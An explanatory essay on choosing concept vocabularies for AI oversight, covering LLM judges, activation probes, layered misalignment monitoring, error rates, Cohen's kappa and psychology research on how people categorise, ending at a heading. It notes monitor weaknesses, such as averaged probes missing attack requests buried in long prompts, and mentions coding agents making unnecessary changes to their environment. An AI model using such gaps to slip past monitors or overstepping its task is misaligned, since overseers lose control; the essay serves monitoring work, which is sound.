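# Choosing human concepts for overseeing AI systems

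## How human concepts are used to oversee AI systems

Developers of AI systems, and the companies that deploy them, check the systems' behaviour for named concepts such as harassment, fraud, deception or sabotage. These concepts make up a concept vocabulary, the set of terms overseers use to state what they are looking for in a system's behaviour or internal activity. A monitor is any person, program or model that checks for one of these concepts. Most of the terms are ordinary words, and people disagreed about their boundaries long before chatbots existed.

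Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write an anonymous note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs, and a monitor must decide whether to flag the conversation as harassment. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda of Cisco (2026) had four annotators label this request using the same written definition of harassment, which runs to more than 300 lines. Two flagged it and two did not. Berlin and Swanda suspect that the two who did not flag it thought of it as hate speech instead.

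### One word in four places

The word "harassment" enters the oversight of that chatbot through a specification, through annotators' labels, through an LLM judge and through a probe.

A specification is a document that explains how to apply a concept or rule. Some developers call theirs a constitution or a model spec. Published definitions of harassment are short, and they differ. OpenAI's moderation service covers content that expresses, incites or promotes "harassing language towards any target", but doesn't define "harassing". NVIDIA's AEGIS taxonomy includes content that someone may use to "torment or annoy" people in real life. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has no separate category for harassment and covers it under non-violent crimes, sex crimes and hate. Cisco's long version requires a real target, hostile personal intent, and targeting behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening.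 The note to the classmate meets this definition, but a request for a convincing bomb threat does not, because it has no identifiable victim. The four annotators split evenly on that request too.

Automatic detectors are trained on annotators' labels and tested against them. When annotators disagree, the usual practice is to take the majority vote, as Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. If the vote is tied, someone has to choose the label or drop the case.

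An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether a case meets a written definition. In Cisco's set-up, the prompt assigns the model the role of a content-moderation expert and names the category, then gives the full definition, followed by the full conversation. The model must return a short reason, a 0 or 1 each for harassing intent and harassing content, and a confidence score from 1 to 5. Where the definition doesn't settle a case, the model relies on whatever meaning of the category's name it learned in training.

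A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept in a model's internal activity. Unlike the judge, it learns the concept only from labelled examples, without using the text of the definition.

### Activations and probes

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every token. These lists, called activations, encode what the model has computed so far about the token and its surroundings. Engineers can record them while the model runs.

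To build a linear probe for harassment, an engineer collects conversations labelled 1 (harassing) or 0 (not), runs each one through the model, and stores the activations from one layer, often near the middle of the stack. In the simplest version the engineer averages the activations over all tokens in the conversation. Call that average x. The probe's output is

score = σ(w · x + b)

where w holds one weight for each number in x, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b to shrink a penalty that grows as the scores move away from the labels. In geometric terms, the weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, and the score reflects how far a conversation lies along it. The engineer then fixes a threshold, and any conversation that scores above it raises an alarm.

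Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes of this kind at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Their averaged linear probe missed about 14% of attack requests in short prompts but 99% of those in very long ones, because a few harmful lines barely change the average over a long text. Their better designs score short stretches of text and use the highest score.

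Concept bottleneck models first map an input to a list of named concepts and then predict from that list alone, so a person can check which concepts drove the prediction. Oesterling and colleagues built such models on a list of 483 concepts to reconstruct how individual annotators decide that a text is unsafe.

### Error rates and AUROC

Testing a monitor means comparing its output with reference labels. The true-positive rate is the share of real cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both, so each rate is hard to interpret without the other.

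AUROC summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. For example, if a detector gives three harassing conversations scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.6 and 0.2, the harassing conversation scores higher in five of the six possible harassing-harmless pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, the same detector has a true-positive rate of two in three and a false-positive rate of one in two, so a detector with a respectable AUROC can still be too unreliable to use as an alarm.

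*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a technique in which Claude receives a short instruction after each response to assess the safety of the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, this technique flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%. A stronger model with its own prompt produced the reference labels, so the 78% measures agreement with that model, and a harm that both models overlook does not count as an error.

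The share of alarms that are false also depends on how rare the target behavior is. Berlin and Swanda put the base rate of harassment in Cisco's production traffic at 0.88%. If a monitor with Anthropic's error rates ran on 100,000 conversations with that base rate, it would catch about 686 of the 880 harassing ones and raise about 991 false alarms. Roughly six in ten alarms would be false, even though the monitor would flag only about 1% of the non-harassing conversations.

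The choice of harmless test cases can change the result even more. Kramár and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash as an LLM judge for cyberattack requests. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14% of legitimate security questions that resemble attacks.

### Four demands on a vocabulary

People who choose concepts for overseeing an AI system want concepts that different people apply consistently, that a monitor can detect, and that together cover what can go wrong. They also want the overseer to know what to do when a label is positive. A concept that does well on one of these criteria often does badly on another.

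If people don't use a word in the same way, there is no stable set of correct answers. Many everyday categories are matters of degree, so there will always be borderline cases on which competent users of a word disagree, but a team can reduce their number by defining the category tightly. Cisco's first full definition of harassment, from February 2025, did this by requiring an identifiable real target, hostile personal intent and sustained targeting, and by excluding political criticism of public figures. The definition produced few false alarms (1.7%) but missed 65% of the harassment in the test set. Of the 26 missed cases, 17 were requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment, so the definition's clear criteria had mostly excluded cases that people agreed on. Several rounds of revision reduced the miss rate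 only to 48%.

Concepts also differ in how readily a probe can learn them. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs (2026)* compared probes trained on 590 examples with probes trained on 80. Those for "high-stakes" and "harmful" conversations lost a few hundredths of AUROC with the smaller set, while those for "instruction" lost up to 0.21. If a model does not divide the world as people do (an ontology mismatch), it may have no internal representation that matches a human concept. A concept that is easy to detect can still be a poor choice for oversight. For cyberattacks, the easiest concept to detect would probably be the topic of computer security, which has a distinctive vocabulary. But a probe for that topic would also flag students asking how the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax worked and engineers asking for code reviews, so a reviewer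 could not act on its alarms.

Broad categories improve coverage. Cisco's "non-violent crime" category includes both film piracy and the synthesis of nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids, so fewer crimes fall outside it. But an overseer who knows only that something was flagged under that category can't tell whether to ignore it or escalate it. Breadth also makes it harder for annotators to agree. Only one annotator in four flagged a question about downloading a copyrighted film for free, although the definition explicitly lists piracy.

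To make labels more useful for deciding what to do, Berlin and Swanda split each category into intent (the user is trying to cause or obtain harm) and content (harmful material appears in the conversation). A single "harassment" label would merge two cases that need different responses. In the first, a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the chatbot refuses, so there is intent without content. The operator of a consumer chatbot may take no action because nothing harmful reached anyone, while a company's security team may want a record in case the user tries again. In the second, a user innocently asks for a summary of a forum thread that coordinates abuse. There is content without intent, and the remedy is to block the summary.

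Intent, however, is hard to judge consistently. One user asked how to build a botnet, a network of remotely controlled computers, on their own equipment "for learning", and how to make it as hard to detect as possible. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted the educational purpose. The five other LLM judges flagged the request as cybercrime, and Berlin and Swanda class it as ambiguous under their own definition. Intent would be the most useful label to a security team, but it depends on how suspicious the reader already is.

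### Monitoring practice in 2026

These choices matter more now because language models do a growing share of the labelling, often with very little text to guide them. Deployed taxonomies typically define a category in one or two sentences, according to Berlin and Swanda, and everyone who uses them fills the gaps from their own background. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label chatbot responses about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe, and pairs of models gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the samples. The dataset came without detailed guidelines, and the models (GPT-4o, a smaller version of it and three small Qwen models) are old by late-2026 standards, so the figure is better evidence of how much the word "unsafe" leaves open when undefined than of how well a current model can follow a good definition.

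Developers also train probes on model-written text. Real examples are scarce for the concepts they most want to monitor, so the standard method, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, is to have a language model write the labelled conversations. A probe for harassment may then learn to detect what a language model tends to write when prompted for harassment, which may differ from harassment in real traffic.

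*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes how probes went from an analysis tool to production monitors for misuse, and attributes their appeal to low cost, because the model computes the activations anyway. Running a second language model of similar ability on every conversation could double the cost. Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect cyberattack requests, drawing on work by Kramár and colleagues. They also tested a system in which the probe settles the clear cases and an LLM judge reads only the uncertain ones. The judge read fewer than one prompt in ten, and the combined system missed fewer attacks than the judge did alone.

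A probe may also need repair after a developer updates the model it monitors. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines how old probes perform on updated models. Some stopped working well, but in a targeted set of these cases the researchers could repair them by realigning the activations, without new labels. That suggests the updates had moved the relevant signal rather than erased it.

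OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. Probes form the bottom layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. People in such a system mostly see what the lower layers pass up, so a harm outside the system's vocabulary of concepts may never reach them. Anthropic's experience suggests that such gaps exist. Its self-assessment method starts from a broad question about safety and returns a type of harm and a priority score for human review. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has found large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had not identified.

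## Picking concepts that people share

A team choosing a concept vocabulary can save itself trouble by starting with words its annotators already apply in the same way. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people sort things under everyday nouns such as "fruit", "vehicle" and "weapon", and their experiments give some idea of which words those are. The experiments tested words like "furniture" rather than oversight terms like "sabotage", so any conclusions about oversight are inferences.

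### Definitions and family resemblance

On the classical view of concepts, each category has a short list of required features. Its members are exactly the things that have all of these features, and every member is an equally good example. Some words do work like this. For example, a grandmother is the mother of a parent, whether or not she has white hair and bakes cookies.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for such lists for common nouns. They took six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) with 20 members each, and gave 400 students 90 seconds per item to write down its attributes. Four categories had exactly one attribute that held for all 20 members, and two had none. Even these shared attributes often didn't distinguish the category from others. For example, people eat every fruit, but they also eat bread.

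The members' attributes overlapped instead. One item has attributes A and B, another has B and C, and a third has C and D, so each item resembles some of the others but no attribute is common to all of them. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had called this pattern a family resemblance. To measure it, Rosch and Mervis scored each attribute from 1 to 20 by how many members of the category had it, and gave each item the sum of its attributes' scores. They then compared these sums with people's ratings of typicality, or how good an example of the category each item is. The two rankings nearly matched, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94 (1 would mean the same order), the highest being for "weapon". A gun was the best example of a weapon, while words, a foot and a screwdriver were near the bottom of the list.

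The same data explain why people still believe that categories have definitions. The five most typical weapons had nine attributes in common and the five least typical had none. For vehicles the counts were 36 and 2. Students who heard these results generally insisted that the members of a category must have many attributes in common, even when they couldn't name one that had no counterexample. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people who hear a category's name think of its best examples, which do have a lot in common.

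Someone drafting a definition of harassment can fall for the same illusion. The drafter pictures a stalker who sends daily threats and lists what such cases share. The resulting conditions look complete until a less typical case comes up. Cisco's first definition of harassment may be an example, since the cases it missed were mostly requests to defame politicians.

### The basic level

People can name the same object at several levels, such as fruit, apple and Granny Smith. Rosch and Mervis argue that one of these levels is basic, the broadest one at which members of a category still share many attributes. Apples have a great deal in common, including their shape and how you eat them, while fruit in general have little in common. Granny Smiths have slightly more in common than apples do, but the narrower word adds little because they share most of it with other apples. Adults usually call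 things by their basic-level names, and children learn those names first.

If the basic level is where people's ideas of a category are most alike, a vocabulary should avoid both very broad and very narrow words. The newest test of this idea supports only half of it. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, had 125 people define nine nouns in 100 to 150 characters, by completing sentences such as "A plant is...". A language model built for comparing sentences turned each definition into a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for its meaning. For any two people's definitions of a word, the dissimilarity is

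d = (1 − cos) / 2

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. The sharedness of a word is 1 minus the average of d over all pairs of people, so identical definitions would give 1.

| Domain | Broad | Basic | Narrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | plant 0.787 | flower 0.814 | rose 0.846 |
| Artefact | clothing 0.809 | jacket 0.847 | blazer 0.833 |
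| Social | game 0.789 | board game 0.815 | chess 0.822 |

The broad word has the lowest score in every row, and its 95% confidence interval never overlaps with that of the basic-level word. Moving from the basic-level word to a narrower one has mixed results. Roses score clearly higher than flowers, but the intervals for chess and board games overlap, as do those for jackets and blazers. Clothing is the only category where the basic-level word scores highest, and its lead is within the margin of error. Durstewitz and Buehler also expected people to agree more about natural things, since nature rather than convention determines what a plant is, but they found no such advantage.

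This is a small study. Each cell of the table holds a single word, most of the participants were young, and four in five were not native speakers of English. A second result may matter more to anyone who hopes that a shared definition will produce shared labels. The participants also chose which of two descriptions better matched their idea of each word, for instance a tall oak in a wild forest or a small potted orchid for "plant". A program that picked the description closer to the person's own definition was right 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When it used somebody else's definition, it was right 60.6% of the time. So a person's own definition was only slightly better than somebody else's for predicting which examples that person would favour. Two annotators could write near-identical definitions of harassment and still disagree about whether a conversation contains it.

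### Borderline cases and the threshold model

*Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978) reports the classic experiment on disagreement about category membership. McCloskey and Glucksberg gave 30 Princeton students 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the first thing belonged to the second category. The same students answered again about four weeks later. A separate group of 24 rated how typical each thing was of its category. The students agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers when the thing was very typical or very atypical. They agreed, for example, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. For things in the middle, such as bookends as furniture, they disagreed with each other and often contradicted their earlier answers.

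In their figures for "vehicle", everyone accepted a car and nobody accepted an apartment. The students split almost evenly on a parachute, which had an average typicality of 4.38 out of 10, with 52% saying yes and 48% saying no. Two students picked at random would therefore disagree about it half the time (2 × 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.50). Only 30% of the students changed their own answer between sessions, so part of the disagreement came from lasting differences between people and part from the same people wavering.

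James Hampton, a psychologist at City University in London, has a simple model that accounts for both. A person judges how similar the item is to their idea of the category and says yes if the similarity exceeds some cut-off. People agree on the similarities but set different cut-offs. Verheyen, Hampton and Storms (2010), in *A probabilistic threshold model*, turned this into a formula borrowed from educational testing:

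P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − c)))

Here s is the item's similarity to the category, c is the person's cut-off, and a sets how sharply the chance of a yes rises as s passes c. When s equals c, the chance of a yes is 50%. Because each answer is partly random, the same person can say yes in March and no in April without changing their cut-off.

To see how it works, take a = 1, put the car at a similarity of 7 and the parachute at 0.1, and imagine three people with cut-offs of −2, 0 and 2. (These numbers are invented, and chosen to come out near the real percentages.)

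| Person | Cut-off | Car: chance of yes | Parachute: chance of yes | Parachute: chance of changing answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | −2 | over 99% | 89% | 19% |
| Middling | 0 | over 99% | 52% | 50% |
| Strict | 2 | over 99% | 13% | 23% |

For the strict person and the parachute, s − c is 0.1 − 2 = −1.9, and 1 / (1 + e^1.9) is 0.13. Averaged over the three people, the parachute gets a yes 52% of the time, and 31% of answers change when people are asked again, much as in the experiment. The car is so far above everyone's cut-off that the differences between people never show. A test set full of obvious cases therefore makes annotators look unanimous whatever their cut-offs are.

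*Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) tests the model on real data by reanalyzing 482 of McCloskey and Glucksberg's items, using typicality in place of similarity. After a correction for the range of items in each category, typicality alone accounted for about 86% of the variation in how many people said an item belonged to its category. Some of that success comes from easy items, such as a bee, which nobody would call a bird. But among the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of people accepted, predicted and actual shares still correlated at 0.85. The fitted curve crosses 50% acceptance at a typicality of about 5.1 out of 10, rising to 72% one point higher and falling to 28% one point lower. A small change in typicality can therefore change many people's answers about a middling case, but almost nobody's about a clear one.

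About one item in 13 departed widely from the curve. More people accepted a tomato as a fruit than its typicality predicted, and fewer accepted a whale as a fish, presumably because they knew some botany or zoology and let it override appearances. Fewer people than predicted accepted refrigerators, stoves and sewing machines as furniture. Hampton suggests that people had a better category for these items, appliances, and tended to treat the two categories as exclusive. Cisco's annotators may have treated harassment and hate speech the same way when they disagreed about the note to the Jewish classmate. Annotators can easily make this mistake when categories overlap, unless they know that a case can belong to more than one.

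Typicality also differs from degree of membership. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) treats them as two different functions of one underlying similarity. Typicality keeps rising with similarity after membership has reached its maximum, so a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin even though both are fully birds. An annotator who calls a case "not a typical example of fraud" may therefore have no doubt that it is fraud.

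### Differences between people

The threshold model assumes that everyone judges similarity on the same scale, so people can have only a cut-off difference, where they disagree about how similar something must be before they say yes. But people may also apply different criteria to the same word, which is a criterion difference. One person may count jogging as a sport because it is strenuous, and another may count darts because it takes skill. Agreeing on a cut-off would not resolve their disagreement, because they rank the activities differently. Statisticians can separate cut-off differences from criterion differences if they have enough labels from each person.

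People may often use different criteria for even the plainest words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people online, assigned each one an animal or an American politician, and asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a penguin or a whale. Each person answered 36 of these questions twice in one sitting and gave the same answer 88% of the time, but agreement between people averaged only 50%. The researchers then grouped people with similar patterns of answers, using a method that penalises unnecessary groups. They found between 5 and 13 versions of each animal concept in their sample, and between 9 and 19 for each politician.

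The study by Marti and colleagues is good evidence that people hold stable, differing ideas of the same word, but its 50% figure isn't a rate of agreement to expect from annotators. The figure can't be plain pairwise agreement. On a question with two options, if a share p of people choose the first, two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than one half, yet Marti and colleagues report averages as low as 33% for some words. The measure also concerns similarity between animals, and people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin may still agree perfectly on which birds are finches.

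A second finding doesn't depend on that figure. For every question, participants guessed how many people out of 100 would answer as they did. They guessed about two thirds almost regardless of the true number, even when hardly anybody agreed with them. Their guesses rose only when real agreement exceeded roughly 80%. Annotators with the same blind spot won't think to report an ambiguous word, because each assumes the others read it the same way. If a project lead asks whether everyone is clear on what "harassment" means, they will probably say yes even if they understand the word differently.

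Marti and colleagues also had 1,000 people judge whether various adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful. Most agreed that Donald Trump is rich, but they disagreed about whether he is interesting. Marti and colleagues point out that some of this disagreement may come from the adjectives themselves, because people can mean different things by "interesting". This is a reason to be cautious about evaluative words in a concept vocabulary, and many oversight terms ("toxic", "inappropriate", "manipulative") are evaluative.

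### Features of the thing and relations to other things

Some categories rest mainly on intrinsic features, which an item has by itself, such as wings or a stem. Others rest on relations to something else. An object is a weapon, for instance, largely because of what somebody can do to somebody else with it. In the 1980s psychologists used new experiments and reanalyses of older data to test whether this difference affects agreement. They found that people agreed less about what belonged to the relational categories and, when they could give graded answers, more often said that a thing belonged to some degree. Judgements of membership also followed typicality more closely in these categories, so fewer poor examples still counted fully as members.

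A later experiment also suggests this. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006), in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, collected yes-or-no judgements on items in eight categories. The share of people who gave the minority answer on an item averaged 14.6% for fish, insects, fruits and vegetables and 21.2% for furniture, tools, sports and sciences. Whether something is furniture or a tool depends on what people use it for, and whether something is a sport depends on its rules and purpose, but whether something is an insect doesn't depend on its surroundings. The experiment wasn't designed to separate relational from intrinsic categories, though, and the two groups differ in other ways. For example, people learn about insects from biology lessons that give everyone the same rule.

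Durstewitz and Buehler found that natural words had no advantage, but they measured how similar people's definitions were. People can describe a plant in different words and still point to the same plants. For labelling, agreement on cases is the more relevant evidence, and it favours intrinsic features.

### What context changes

All of these experiments asked about words in isolation, but annotators label conversations with a policy, a product and a transcript in front of them. If context changes what people mean by a word, the results might not carry over to annotation.

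*Some New Evidence for Concept Stability* (Scott, 2003) reviews evidence that typicality changes with context. The psychologists Roth and Shoben had people read a sentence about two secretaries gossiping over a beverage during their morning break, and then rate how well various drinks fitted the word "beverage" in that sentence. People rated coffee and tea as much better examples than they do without the sentence. Lawrence Barsalou found that American students judged robins and sparrows to be typical birds from an American viewpoint, and swans and peacocks to be typical from what they took to be a Chinese one. Even with no change of viewpoint, any two people's typicality ratings correlated at only 0.30 to 0.60 on average, and people's ratings correlated at about 0.80 with their own from another day. Barsalou concluded that people build a concept anew each time they need it and have no fixed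 concept stored in memory.

That suggested that people who disagree about borderline cases, such as whether a television is furniture, may be answering different questions. One may be thinking about how a living room looks and another about where the sockets should go. If so, giving everyone the same context should remove much of the disagreement.

Hampton and colleagues tested this with 60 students at the University of Chicago, in three groups of 20. The students judged 24 items in each of the eight categories and repeated the task three to four weeks later. One group saw only the category names. A second was given technical purposes, such as deciding what counts as furniture under tax regulations. The third was given practical ones, such as setting up a stock database for a department store. The average share of minority answers was 18.6% with no purpose, 17.1% with a practical purpose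 and 18.0% with a technical one, and the differences were within chance. Agreement had room to improve, since the minority share reached about 35% for items of middling typicality, and the experiment was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a change of five points. Consistency between sessions was about 90% in all three groups.

The students may have skimmed the instructions, so in a second experiment 40 new students explained each scenario aloud and spent a minute saying how they would approach the task before they began. Disagreement stayed at 17% under the practical purposes and rose from 18% to 21% under the technical purposes. Recordings show that the students had understood the scenarios, but most planned to go by the item's characteristics and their gut feeling. Hampton and colleagues think the extra disagreement might come from students each inventing a different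 rule. If so, asking annotators to reason carefully about a high-stakes label without giving them a rule could make their labels less consistent.

One combination did work as predicted. When students sorted tools for the department store, disagreement fell from 21% to 17%, and consistency between sessions rose from 87% to 90%. Furniture showed a similar effect, with students becoming less willing to include electrical appliances. They seem to have pictured a store that sells refrigerators and televisions in a separate department.

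These results are consistent once you separate typicality from membership, and a purpose from a situation. In a sentence about a farmyard, a chicken becomes a better example of a bird than a robin, but it was already well above everyone's cut-off for being a bird. Typicality can therefore change a great deal without anyone's answer about membership changing from yes to no. Barsalou, and Roth and Shoben, measured typicality, while Hampton and colleagues counted yes and no answers about membership.

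As for the second distinction, people given a purpose such as "this is for tax regulations" learn that the answer matters, but not which features should decide it. They can work that out from a familiar situation such as a department store, because everyone knows roughly how one is laid out. Hampton and colleagues describe an unpublished study by Braisby and Franks that fits this reading, because each role people were asked to adopt implies a criterion. People asked to think like a sculptor gave more weight to looks when deciding what to call an egg, which favours a chocolate Easter egg. People asked to think like a biologist gave more weight to what the thing really is, which favours a scrambled one. When Yeh and Barsalou had people rate typicality with a specific context in mind, the correlation between different people rose from 0.45 to 0.70, so a context that everyone can picture does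 bring people's ideas closer together. It is less certain that it would do as much for yes-or-no labels. Hampton and colleagues used the department store only for tools and furniture. It made people's answers more consistent between sessions for both, but clearly reduced disagreement between people only for tools.

Scott objects that such contexts don't change a concept, and that people who rate drinks for the secretaries are using a new, narrower concept, something like "beverage that secretaries drink in the morning". This dispute is important for the theory of concepts but makes little difference to someone choosing words for AI oversight, because either way people agree more when the question is more specific.

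Some words always need a context. In Hampton's example, a violent hamster may be much less violent than a friendly pit bull. "Violent", "tall" and "bully" depend on how far something lies along a scale, and people can't judge whether it lies far enough without knowing what to compare it with. "Harassment" is probably similar, since an insult that passes for banter between players of an online shooter would be serious from a manager to a trainee. Telling annotators that the chatbot serves twelve-year-olds on a homework site might therefore help, because it gives them a standard of comparison. On this evidence, it would barely help to tell them that their labels will decide who loses an account, because that only gives them a purpose.

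### Predictions for oversight words

The predictions below extrapolate from studies of everyday nouns, mostly done with university students, to words such as "fraud" and "sabotage". They are about how similarly people will apply a word before anyone gives them a detailed specification.

People should agree least on very broad words. The things called "harmful" or "unsafe", like those called "fruit" or "game", have little in common, and people who think of different best examples will draw the boundaries in different places. People should agree more on "threat" or "phishing" (tricking someone into giving up a password). The experiments don't support choosing the narrowest words possible, because the gains below the basic level were uneven. Each narrow word also covers less of what can go wrong. It also isn't obvious which oversight words are at the basic level. Rosch and Mervis could find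 it for furniture by counting attributes, and a team could do the same by asking annotators to list the features of a dozen cases and counting how many recur. Broad categories also include atypical members. Film piracy is an atypical "non-violent crime", much as a parachute is an atypical "vehicle", which may be why most of Cisco's annotators didn't flag film piracy.

People should agree more on words for intrinsic features of a text than on words for relations. Anyone can tell whether a message contains a credit card number by reading it. But whether the message is harassment depends on who sent it, who received it and their history, and whether a code change is sabotage depends on what its author was supposed to be doing. This is discouraging, since most of what overseers worry about is relational. If annotators disagree because each imagines a different relationship between sender and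 target, showing them the facts of that relationship should help, much as the shop floor helped with tools. Where the record lacks those facts, a narrower intrinsic concept may be the best option for a monitor.

Concrete words should do better than abstract ones, but here the evidence is weakest. Durstewitz and Buehler cite earlier work in which people's ideas of a word varied more as the word became more abstract, and the split between "slippery" and "graceful" in Marti and colleagues' data fits that pattern. But *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.6 billion quick drawings of 344 common concepts and found that drawings of the same concept typically split into two distinct forms, such as a whole pizza and a slice. Ratings of how concrete a concept is didn't predict how uniformly people drew it, nor did most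 ratings of its links to the senses, although people did draw concepts more uniformly when they were rated as more closely tied to touch or to the use of hands and arms. The study has two limitations here. A drawing game can only include concepts that people can draw, so concreteness may have varied too little for an effect to show, and people who draw different pizzas presumably agree on what is a pizza. The study is therefore evidence that a concrete word may not call up the same picture in everyone's mind, but much weaker evidence about words like "manipulation".

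The three properties also tend to occur together. "Contains a home address" is narrower, more concrete and less relational than "privacy violation", and the experiments on everyday nouns can't show which of those differences would most increase agreement among annotators. Better agreement also wouldn't make it the better concept to monitor, since many messages that contain a home address are harmless, such as pizza orders.

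## Measuring agreement and finding why annotators disagree

Studies of fruit and furniture can suggest which words to try, but a team has to test whether its own annotators share a concept. To do this, two or more people label the same conversations without conferring, and the team compares their labels. The most obvious measure is the share of conversations on which two people agree, but this can be very high even when they seldom flag the same ones.

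### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, read the same 1,000 conversations and each flag 50 as harassment. Only 20 conversations are on both lists.

| | Ben flags | Ben passes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana flags | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Ana passes | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 940 conversations, or 94%. But nearly all of that is agreement about harmless conversations, and two people flagging at random would do almost as well. If each flagged a random 5%, both would flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the conversations and both would pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so they would agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

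κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. Several published scales translate kappa into words such as "fair" or "good", but Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

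Kappa also depends on how common the concept is in the cases being labeled. Kowalska and colleagues use data from two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit to breed. The vets agreed on 53 dogs (88%), yet kappa was only 0.18, because almost every dog passed. When the researchers altered the data to make passes and fails about equally common, but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. So a team can't compare kappa for harassment in ordinary traffic with kappa for harassment in a test set where half the cases are positive.

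The remedy they suggest is to report agreement separately for each answer. If a is the number of cases that both people flag, and b and c are the numbers that only one of them flags, then

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

For Ana and Ben this is 40 / 100, or 40%. The same calculation for the conversations they pass gives 97%. An overseer needs the 40% figure, because it means that when Ana flags a conversation, Ben also flags it only two times in five. For the dogs, agreement was 94% on passes and 22% on fails.

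When positive cases are rare, an LLM judge can have high raw agreement with people and still miss every case they flag. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with people on a sample of 200 runs by coding agents. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on whether an agent had read the right files, but −0.01 on whether it had made unnecessary changes to its computing environment. The researchers attribute the negative figure largely to the rarity of such changes, and note that raw agreement was high. I think that explanation overrates the judge. Suppose the people flag two runs out of 200 and the judge flags two different ones. Raw agreement is 98% and kappa is −0.01, but the judge has missed both runs that the people flagged. Rarity does make kappa unstable, though. If the judge and the people had shared just one of their two flagged runs, kappa would have been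 about 0.5. A near-zero kappa based on a handful of positive cases is therefore a reason to collect more of them before drawing any conclusion.

High raw agreement can also come from a judge that gives nearly everything the same label. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges assess the same chatbot replies in six languages. On replies giving advice in areas such as finance, the judge Command-A gave the same safety verdict across languages 98.67% of the time. But its Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two sets of labels, was only 0.09. Vishnubhotla and colleagues treat a judge as reliable only when both figures are high.

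### Agreement on hard cases

Kappa also falls when a team tests only difficult cases. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, asked people to read a prompt, write one sentence about what the user was trying to achieve, and rate the prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. They picked prompts to which an automatic classifier gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. For the 225 prompts that more than one person labelled, kappa was 0.55 after the researchers reduced the scale to safe or harmful.

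That figure would be disappointing on ordinary traffic, but it is hard to judge here. If the labels were evenly split between safe and harmful, a kappa of 0.55 would correspond to raw agreement of about 78%. If we added three obvious prompts for every difficult one, again half of them harmful, and the same people agreed on all of the added prompts, raw agreement would rise to 94% and kappa to 0.89, even though the labels on the difficult prompts hadn't changed. Ana and Ben had the same raw agreement, with a kappa less than half as high. Also, prompts selected because they confuse a classifier need not confuse a person. About 70% of these were adversarial prompts, which often disguise what the user wants.

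A team should probably measure agreement on two samples and report the results separately. A random sample of traffic shows how often annotators will disagree in practice, but at Cisco's base rate of 0.88%, a thousand random conversations would contain only about nine cases of harassment. A sample of suspected and borderline cases shows where annotators draw the line differently and provides enough disagreements to study.

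### Cut-off differences and criterion differences

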